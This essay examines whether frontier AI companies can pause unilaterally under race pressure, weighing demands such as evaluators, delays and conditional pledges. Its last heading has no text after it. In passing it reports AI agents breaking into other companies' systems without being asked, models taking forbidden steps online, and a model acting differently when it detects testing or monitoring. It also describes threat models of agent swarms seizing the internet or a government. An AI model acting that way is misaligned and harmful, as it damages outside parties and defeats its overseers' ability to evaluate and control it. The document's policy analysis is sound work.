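# Can frontier AI companies slow down alone? Race pressure and the limits of unilateral concession

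## What activists ask of AI companies and what it would cost to agree

A frontier AI company is a developer that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 the term usually covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Activists, including protesters, campaign groups and some of the companies' employees, want these developers to slow down or stop. The leaders of several of the companies agree that the race is too fast but continue to take part in it. The usual defence is that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals without making anyone safer. If that is right, activists can get very little from any single company. But the defence may be only partly right, in which case activists need to know which demands a company could grant.

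On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Releases continued, and *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026), an Indian newspaper article, counts 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, bringing the four companies' total for the year to 44. The developers had probably begun work on most of the 12 before September, so the count is weak evidence about what the leaders did after their statements.

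Some observers doubt that the leaders of AI companies really want to slow down. Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. He left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they did not, he would regard their appeal as an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season ploy.

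Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributed his change of mind to recursive self-improvement and an incident at OpenAI. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) defines the full form as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei thinks a weaker form has been under way across the industry since roughly the summer.

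In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and he acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Google and Meta are also among the companies that have reported models under test taking unforeseen or forbidden steps since July, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP. Some of those models reached the internet and entered websites, so far without major consequences.

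Leaders who believe all this and still keep going may be caught in a collective action problem. Every member of a group would gain if all of them acted, but whoever acts first bears the burden alone, so nobody acts. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, applies the idea to AI. While a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Recursive self-improvement would make a pause set a company back further. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind a rival whose models did all the research. According to 80,000 Hours, many experts expect this, though nobody has observed it yet.

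### How close together the companies stand

The argument has force only if the companies are close enough for a few weeks to matter, and at the end of 2026 they are. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into second place, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic's lead also depends on how much computation the user pays for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the leading models tie at 62 once Fable 5.2 runs below its maximum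 setting (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

Other measures rank the companies differently but show similarly small gaps. On the index of Epoch AI, a research institute, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top in October, and Google was closer to them than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Three weeks later Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google leads on the Arena platform, where users vote between anonymous answers. In the last week of November it held the first three places on the general list, followed by a Meta model and Anthropic's best, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only 26 points separated first place (1527) from tenth. No OpenAI model made the top ten, and the highest Chinese model was 22nd.

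Dima reports Anthropic's estimate that a few months often separate the main American developers and that the large Chinese ones trail Anthropic by six to 12 months. A six-week delay is therefore a sizeable part of any American company's lead. With leads this small, a company has more to lose by agreeing to demands that affect training or sales, though this matters much less for a demand to publish a report.

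### Seven demands, from cheap to costly

"Slow down" can refer to many different demands, some of which would set a company back far more than others. The table orders the main ones by how much a company would lose if it agreed to them while its rivals carried on.

| Demand | What the company gives up |
|---|---|
| Publish more about models and their risks | Staff time and some commercial secrecy |
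| Admit outside evaluators | Control over what outsiders see and report |
| Delay a release | Weeks or months of income from a finished model |
| Delay a training run | Time at the frontier, since later models slip too |
| Promise to stop if others stop | Little at first; a full stop if rivals accept |
| Stop alone for a time | Ground to every rival for as long as the pause lasts |
| Stop for good | Its future as a frontier developer |

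Whether AI companies can concede depends on which step they are asked to take. They can clearly concede on publication. On 30 November OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity over time, although it regards them as competitively sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest available approximation to a model's IQ.

Companies can also give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing, employee-like access to their models and training processes. Amodei committed Anthropic to this unilaterally in September, and he reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work has begun. OpenAI has since agreed to "at least some form" of the same arrangement, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

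The record on withholding models is mixed. OpenAI has restricted its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers, PYMNTS reported. But according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe.

Training runs are closer to the core of the business, but Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model by a matter of weeks, from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. Lotz reported that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors.

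A conditional pledge, or promise to stop if others stop, is hard to place on this scale. A company gives up almost nothing by making one unless its rivals accept, and then they give something up too. The pledge ranks above a delayed training run because a company that makes it sincerely has agreed to a full stop. OpenAI's statement goes some way toward such a pledge. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. They don't give a date or name any rival whose agreement would trigger a stop.

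The nearest precedent for a company pausing alone is OpenAI's pause in September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on its own safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Activists who ask for a limited unilateral pause also want the company to invite rivals to join, and would let it end the pause if they do not follow within a set time.

Amodei rejects the last demand, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build the technology safely. Senator Bernie Sanders has taken the demand to Congress, where a company's consent matters less. He wants the law to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

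### Concession costs and disruption costs

The table counts only what a company loses by agreeing, but a company weighs that against what it would lose by refusing. Joseph Luders of Yeshiva University developed this idea in 2006 to explain how American businesses responded to civil rights protest, and later extended it to political authorities. Turner and De Fazio summarise his scheme in *Vacillators or Resisters?*. Concession costs are the "actual or anticipated losses" that follow from granting a movement's demands. Disruption costs are the losses that the movement causes, directly or indirectly, and they measure its leverage over the target. For a store with a whites-only lunch counter, sales lost to a sit-in or boycott are a disruption cost. Any white customers it loses by serving Black customers are a concession cost.

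Luders sorts targets into four types by the costs they face from concession and from disruption. An accommodator has low concession costs and high disruption costs, so it gives the movement what it wants. A resister has high concession costs and low disruption costs, so it holds out. Luders (2012), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, attributes some interests' fierce resistance to civil rights campaigns to this combination. A vacillator has high costs of both kinds and swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression. (A company has no police, so repression would mean something like lawsuits or dismissals.) A conformer has low costs of both kinds, so it has little reason to stand out and follows local custom.

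Luders (2012), in *Conclusion*, holds that the relative size of the two costs is generally enough to predict the response. Turner and De Fazio are less sure. They applied the scheme to the Northern Irish government of 1968, which faced a civil rights movement. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, was under heavy pressure from both the movement and its loyalist opponents, so the scheme predicts that he would vacillate. Instead he resisted throughout and lost his cabinet post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the scheme should also account for ideology and emotion. This matters for AI companies, whose leaders often hold strong views about the technology. A chief executive who believes that the world is safer with his company in front may refuse a pause that the company could afford, or may accept a loss that no protester could have forced on him.

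### One company, two demands

For example, activists might ask Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators and to stop training new models for a year whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic gives up little by accepting the evaluators. They will see confidential work and may report embarrassing incidents, but Anthropic can go on training and selling as before. Refusing could hurt it with the people it most wants to hire. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. A company that recruits on its reputation for caution has more to lose than most from a public refusal, or from a departure like that of Coxon, whose posts drew more than 100 million views. The scheme classes a company with low concession costs and fairly high disruption costs as an accommodator, and Anthropic did agree.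 However, Amodei presents the decision as a matter of conviction, so the case fits the scheme but doesn't prove that pressure caused the decision.

A year's stop would last far longer than the few months that separate the American companies, and it could use up Anthropic's whole estimated lead over its Chinese competitors. Anthropic also has new shareholders to answer to, having raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News. Luders's scheme predicts that a company facing concession costs this high will resist if protest is weak. If protest is strong enough to threaten hiring, sales or the company's standing with legislators, the scheme predicts that the company will vacillate, holding talks and making concessions well short of the demand.

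One could read the six-week delay as a token concession. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but he considers even its best safety practice "woefully inadequate" and objects that it races towards superintelligence to set a good example. Calling the delay "token" still seems too harsh, because six weeks is a real loss when rivals are at most a few months apart, though it is about a ninth of what the imagined activists asked for.

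Activists need to tell these cases apart because their time and public goodwill are limited. Protests, boycotts and resignations make it more damaging for a company to refuse a demand, but no less damaging to agree. If agreeing would do the company too much harm, more pressure will produce token gestures at best, and the effort would be better spent on a smaller demand or on legislators, who can bind all the companies at once, as 80,000 Hours recommends. Activists can just as easily make the opposite mistake and give up when pressure would have worked, if they take a company's word for what a concession would cost. The company has every reason to exaggerate that cost, and it holds most of the figures outsiders would need to check the claim.

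## The view that a company cannot usefully stop alone

A company that refuses to stop alone can argue that stopping would harm the company, or that it would make the world less safe because less careful developers would take its place. The first reason explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, since societies often expect companies to bear losses for public safety. The second, if true, would justify the refusal, and activists who care about safety would have to stop asking the company to stop alone. People who defend the companies often switch between the two reasons, and the first is much easier to prove.

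### Amodei's three steps

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for rules that would bind all frontier AI companies, similar to those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He reserved stricter measures for a time when AI looked more like nuclear material than like aeroplanes. Because every company would have to obey such rules, none would lose ground to a competitor by doing so.

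In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In his view, a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

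His plan has three steps, and Anthropic took only the first of them alone:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he considers them essential for verifying any later promise about pace. He wants governments to require them at Anthropic's rivals too.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
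3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators are useful even if no rival admits them, because they can still report what goes wrong at Anthropic. A speed limit that only Anthropic observed would be less useful, since the most capable models would soon come from companies that ignored it. Amodei mainly fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Any frontier developer could produce such a swarm, so slowing one developer would leave the others as dangerous as before. But his argument for coordination is also partly about the company's interests, since he recommends it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

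The second step also faces a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Amodei argues that the companies need at least a waiver, so that the authorities do not treat a collective slowdown as collusion. That does not answer Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government, because these rules concern agreements between rivals, and a company that decides on its own to delay training its next model needs no waiver. Anthropic's own six-week delay suggests that Amodei thinks some delays by a single company are useful.

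### How the companies' written policies changed

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting that project. The term meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race late in development that left no time for safety. But the promise applied only to careful rivals, so it did not commit OpenAI to stop if a reckless project was in the lead.

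In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they need. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", but this leaves out the conditions. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

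The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by withholding the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. A second system that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger from the first, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify OpenAI taking the same risk.

Anthropic went further by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and was removed in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little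 sense while competitors kept going. He defended the change on the grounds of the world's safety, but sparing Anthropic from pausing also protects its income.

Anthropic did not replace the pledge with a promise to stop if everyone else stopped. Protesters asked for such a promise in March. In *Open Thread 424* (2026) on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that the new policy fell short of an explicit commitment, and he called the protesters' request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

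Under a rule that ties pausing to a significant lead, Anthropic would pause only when pausing was easiest for it. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so if they all adopted the rule, none would pause. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the rule would offer the least protection when the public needed it most. Kaplan may still be right about Anthropic's own case.

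### Alexander's case against SURA

Alexander has no frontier company to protect, so he can make the case on safety alone, as he did around 1 November 2026 in *Against SURA*, a post on the forum LessWrong. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He uses the name for the belief that ethical people, companies and countries must stop, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He says its supporters make three demands of those who are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the alignment problem seriously. Alignment-pilled companies should stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Alignment-pilled countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

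Alexander compares SURA with two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause. Plan C covers everything else, and in practice means the most careful companies stay in the race and try to win. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes how this would work in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies overtake them.

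Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander but tries to summarise his view in terms he would accept. In this summary, Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, and thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome comes from Plan C. The traditional strategy is to campaign for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. Alexander thinks SURA would ruin those preparations by removing the careful companies and employees on whom Plan C depends, and would also make a global pause less likely. He thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of four assumptions: alignment is almost hopeless without a pause, racing is wrong whatever its results, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help to bring about a pause. Mowshowitz considers the point about Plan C the strongest in Alexander's post.

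Some invented figures illustrate how much depends on the careful companies. Suppose that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening, and that things go well in 90% of cases with a pause, in 50% without one if careful companies lead the race, and in 30% without one if they have left it. If the careful companies stay in the race, the overall chance of a good outcome is 58%. If they stop and the chance of a pause stays the same, the chance of a good outcome falls to 42%. Their stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause to about 47% to make up the loss.

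Suppose instead that careful companies make little difference, so that things go well in 35% of cases when they lead and 30% when they do not. Stopping would then need to raise the chance of a pause to only about 27% to be worthwhile. Someone can therefore accept Alexander's reasoning but reject his conclusion if they think the careful companies are not very careful, or if they expect a dramatic exit to change politics.

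### Decker's economic version

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) with an argument about the cost of safety. Mechanize, an AI startup, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent. He argues that a company can reduce the risk of disaster by spending more on monitoring its models during training, or by waiting whenever something looks dangerous. Both cost money. A company with a lead and some market power can pay for them, but one struggling to keep up cannot. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and all of them would have to take more risks.

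Decker adds that a pause now would come too early. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. An AI that caused a catastrophe could not survive it, because nobody has built the robots that would keep its machines running. He also thinks a sudden leap in capability is unlikely, because each new model has needed far more computing power than the last. In 2019, OpenAI declined to release its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. That decision looks silly in hindsight, and he expects a pause on today's models to look just as silly.

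Decker also worries about activists. He believes some of them would oppose AI however safe it was, so companies treat warnings about safety as a ploy. In Luders's terms, this raises the concession cost of even a small demand, because a company that expects each concession to lead to a bigger demand will take the bigger demand into account too. If Decker is right, activists would get more from companies by saying what they would settle for.

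Finally, he argues that nobody will ever know that alignment has been solved, so a pause until it is solved would be permanent. This is a fair objection to an open-ended pause, but not to one with a fixed end date. It also applies to Plan C, because a company that spends its lead on alignment will not know when it has finished either, and will end up stopping that work when a rival gets close.

### The argument in four steps

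Put together, these writers and companies offer an argument of roughly this form:

1. If one company stops, others will build the same systems anyway.
2. The careful company that stops will lose its lead, its staff and its voice in public debate.
3. A careful company with a lead can use it to buy time for safety work.
4. So a careful company that stops alone raises the risk to everyone.

The first step is known as the replaceability argument. Someone who accepts it judges an action by the difference it makes. If another company would do the same work a few weeks later, stopping prevents very little. By itself, this step shows only that stopping is useless. The second step is that stopping is also bad for the company, but the public has a reason to care about the company's losses only if the third step is true as well.

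#### "Others will build it anyway"

This is largely true while the leading American companies are so close together, since any of them would probably build what another gave up. But they might build it later without the leader's work to help them. Companies that are behind can train on the outputs of a leader's models, copy methods that it has already proven and hire people who know how it was done. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

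The estimate is for Chinese developers, who are short of chips and have more to gain from imitation. OpenAI and Google probably depend less on Anthropic's work. They might even speed up if Anthropic stopped, since its customers and researchers would need somewhere to go. A company in third place has fewer followers, so it would delay others less by stopping. The net effect is uncertain, and no one has shown that a company's withdrawal would make no difference at all.

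#### "It will lose its lead, its staff and its voice"

This claim is most likely to be right about the company's lead, since a long enough stop would use it up. The loss per month is also likely to grow as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's agents already do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers.

The effect of a pause on staff is harder to predict. Researchers who want to train the most powerful models might leave a company that no longer trains them, but some leave for the opposite reason, as Coxon did. Rob Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are scared of their staff deciding that they are "the bad guys", because this would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin wants more people to put pressure on the companies, so he has a motive to believe that pressure works, but his claim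 fits with Amodei's own account of recruits who came to Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A company that paused could lose some of the people who build its models and attract others who had refused to work there.

Leading a frontier company seems to help a person get heard. After Amodei's September essay, Altman committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators, and it is hard to imagine him doing so at the request of someone who had left the industry. But a person can also be heard by leaving. Hindustan Times credits Coxon's resignation with bringing the danger into public view.

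A company may also use its influence for its own ends. Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to a single federal court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. Each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also take away American states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic might defend some of these limits as protection against political abuse, which Amodei had worried about in June. Even so, the draft weakens the argument that a careful company should stay in the race so that it can argue for restraint.

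#### "A lead buys time for safety work"

This step is the most important and the weakest. A lead helps only if it is long enough, the company uses it for safety work, and that work succeeds.

The companies whose leaders say they want to slow down have the shortest leads over one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are mostly racing each other, and each leaves the others less time that they could spend on safety. Plan C works best when one careful company is far ahead of the careless ones, and that is not the situation at the end of 2026.

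Companies sometimes use a lead to work on safety, as OpenAI did when it paused in September. But it had already released GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts. 80,000 Hours explains that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down far less of its reasoning once told that someone was reading it. If OpenAI had been following Plan C strictly, it would have used its remaining time to settle these doubts. Nobody outside a company can check whether the last possible moment has come, and its managers have a strong incentive to think that it has. Buterin objects that until that moment, a company following Plan C does the same things as one that is simply racing.

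Supporters of this view also disagree about what extra time would achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes Decker's doubt that a period of "researching alignment" means anything. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix one fault after another without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If he is right, a company can use a lead to improve monitoring, but not to solve alignment in advance.

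Amodei is more hopeful, but his reason weakens the case for staying in front. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well and into how it can go wrong. A company that stopped training new models could still study its current ones. It would lose access to the problems that appear only in stronger models, and in time it might lose the income that pays its researchers. But these losses build up over months and years, so a short pause would cause little of either.

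#### Whether to save the pause for later

If Decker is right that the danger is at least three years away, it makes sense to keep the lead until then. Others think there is much less time. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to brake harder later. Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. In November the research institute METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and several forecasters shortened their estimates. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, now expects an explosive increase in AI capability in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people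 have changed their minds too much, but he too sees a substantial risk that humanity passes the point of no return that year.

These are forecasts, and Decker may be right. But even on his own reasoning, if automated research means that each month of delay will set a company back further, as 80,000 Hours argues, a careful company would lose less by pausing now than in three years. To prefer a later pause, Decker has to show that the value of a month of safety work will grow faster than the loss from a month of delay. It might, because researchers would be studying more dangerous models, but he estimates neither in his post.

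#### "So stopping alone raises the risk"

The conclusion also depends on how much safer the careful company is than the companies that would replace it. Models from several companies have attacked outsiders. According to Hindustan Times, an Anthropic model broke into another company's systems in the mistaken belief that it was in a simulation, whereas OpenAI's model knew what it was doing. That counts in Anthropic's favour, though it is only one comparison between two accidents. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten. If Anthropic's models contribute much to that risk, its withdrawal would remove a source of danger as well as a safeguard.

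### Which stops the argument rules out

All four steps are most convincing against the demand that a company stop permanently. A company that left the frontier for good would lose its place, then many of its staff, and eventually its ability to study the strongest models. If it was more careful than its rivals, the world could well be less safe without it. Alexander attacks this demand, and Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander has chosen the weakest version of a unilateral pause.

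The argument weakens as the stop gets shorter. A six-week delay gives rivals six weeks, and the company may drop from first place to second or third. It still has its researchers, its customers and its access to the frontier, so the argument's second step mostly fails, and without that step there is little reason to think the delay makes the world more dangerous. The most likely bad result is that the company loses income and the delay achieves nothing. That may be reason enough for shareholders to object, but a company that refuses a short delay to protect its income should not claim that it is protecting the public.

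## The view that a company can stop first

People who think a company can stop first give different reasons, which support different demands. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on moral grounds that someone who believes a technology may kill everyone should not help build it, whatever others do. Geoffrey Irving argues on strategic grounds and defends only a pause that the company can end if nobody joins it. Vitalik Buterin argues against the belief that the good side must lead the race, on the grounds that every company can regard itself as the good side.

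### The duty not to help build it

Mowshowitz treats stopping as the obvious response to the danger and writes that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building instead. Defenders of the companies tend to ask activists to prove that a stop would make the world safer, but Mowshowitz wants the company to prove that the world is safer because it carries on. The company has a lot to gain from believing this, which is a reason to ask it for strong evidence.

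A deontological moral rule forbids certain acts because of what they are, even when breaking the rule would have better results. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he agrees that building such a technology looks wrong by that standard.

The argument applies only to people who think the danger is real, and some of them hold senior positions. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation board member, thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if developers took the fastest and easiest route. He hopes for more caution, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. Most of the people who would bear this risk never agreed to it. Saying that someone else would do a job is also usually a poor excuse for doing it. If a gang needs a getaway driver and a dozen people would take the work, the one who accepts is still an accomplice, even though his refusal might not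 have prevented the robbery.

Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, applies this standard to individual employees. She told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She called the researcher Joe Carlsmith a sellout after he joined the company.

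Her organisation, PauseAI US, officially campaigns instead for an international treaty that would bind everyone to pause frontier development until it is safe. Other supporters of a pause also deny that they want one side to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, while the exasperated supporter keeps proposing one that would cover China too. A campaigner can consistently think that governments should stop together and that, until they do, a decent person should not work on frontier models.

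A rule like this affects only people who worry about the dangers of AI. A chief executive who agrees with Decker that AI can't kill everyone in the next few years has no reason to obey it. If the worried companies and researchers stop and the others don't, the least worried people will build the most powerful systems. Alexander therefore thinks calls to stop unilaterally would ruin Plan C, in which careful companies try to win the race and use their lead for safety.

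Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of the strategy could do this. He tentatively expects reasonable forms to help even Plan C. He agrees that the world as a whole should work for a global pause and prepare in case that fails, but he doesn't think every person or group has to do both. On this view, a researcher who leaves to campaign does one part of the work and others do the rest.

Alexander has since argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, that employees who stay could organise. Good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable, so a company would have to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to walk out. Unions also face less scrutiny under competition law than companies do when they negotiate with each other. If OpenAI's managers insisted on a dangerous design because Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts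 at Anthropic whether they would strike against it too, though researchers who had already resigned couldn't take part.

However, the threat works only if the company believes its staff might leave, and resignations like Coxon's make this more believable. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. Alexander's strike is still hypothetical, so a worried employee who stays today is relying on an organisation that may never be strong enough to stop anything.

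How much this matters depends on how strictly one takes the duty. Someone who holds it absolutely will want the company to stop even if stopping makes a catastrophe more likely. Facts about the race can't refute this position, but it won't persuade an executive who judges actions by their results. Under Mowshowitz's version, good evidence that the company lowers the risk would count as a reason to continue. So far, the companies have mostly stated their intentions instead of providing such evidence.

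### Irving's limited unilateral pause

Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes a plan that falls far short of leaving the race. It starts with a frontier company announcing that it has stopped capability research, which is work meant to make models more powerful. In the narrower version, the company stops all its frontier training runs. In the wider version, it also stops small-scale capability research. Small experiments produce the methods for the next large run, so a company that continues them can make up some of the lost time later. The narrower version therefore sets the company back less, but it also slows progress less.

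A company that pauses alone can define the pause around its existing teams and projects. This disrupts the rest of its work less than a shared definition, which would have to fit several companies that organise their work differently. Irving doesn't expect this first definition to be final. The company would tell other companies and countries that it wants to work with them to strengthen the definition and make it more compatible with what they do. A rival could then start with an imperfect pause of its own and bring it into line later.

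Capability researchers would move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs, which partly answers Alexander's worry about losing careful staff. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and similar teams during its six-week delay, and is transferring more than 100 other employees. Some researchers might still leave for a rival that would let them train models, and more would probably go the longer the pause lasted.

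The company would also keep its customers for a time, since it could continue to sell the models it had. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. The income would also help pay for alignment research, which needs expensive computing power and would have to be cut if the company ran out of money. But moving researchers to product work could speed up the race after the pause, because better products also bring in money for future training runs.

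If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. This condition separates Irving's plan from the one Alexander attacks, in which a company stops with no plan for what happens if the race continues. It also deals with Decker's objection that a pause until someone solves alignment would last forever. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doubts that even an open-ended stop would last forever. She compares people who fear this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, she argues, society is unlikely to forget about it. Grace is discussing AI development as a whole, though, and most of it continues when one company stops.

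Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes something similar on a larger scale in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiations for an international slowdown. If China is determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligent AI safe. If he is right, researchers could not finish the safety work during a pause of a few weeks, and most of the value of a limited pause would come from its effect on others.

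Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's plan in some ways. The company chose the terms itself, moved staff to safety work and kept its products on sale. But it postponed the pretraining of one flagship model instead of stopping all capability research, and it will resume when it is satisfied with its own security and alignment work, whatever OpenAI or Google does. The delay may make Anthropic's next model safer, but it gives its rivals no particular reason to stop. Under Irving's plan, they would know that Anthropic's next move depended on theirs.

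### Whether anyone would believe it or follow

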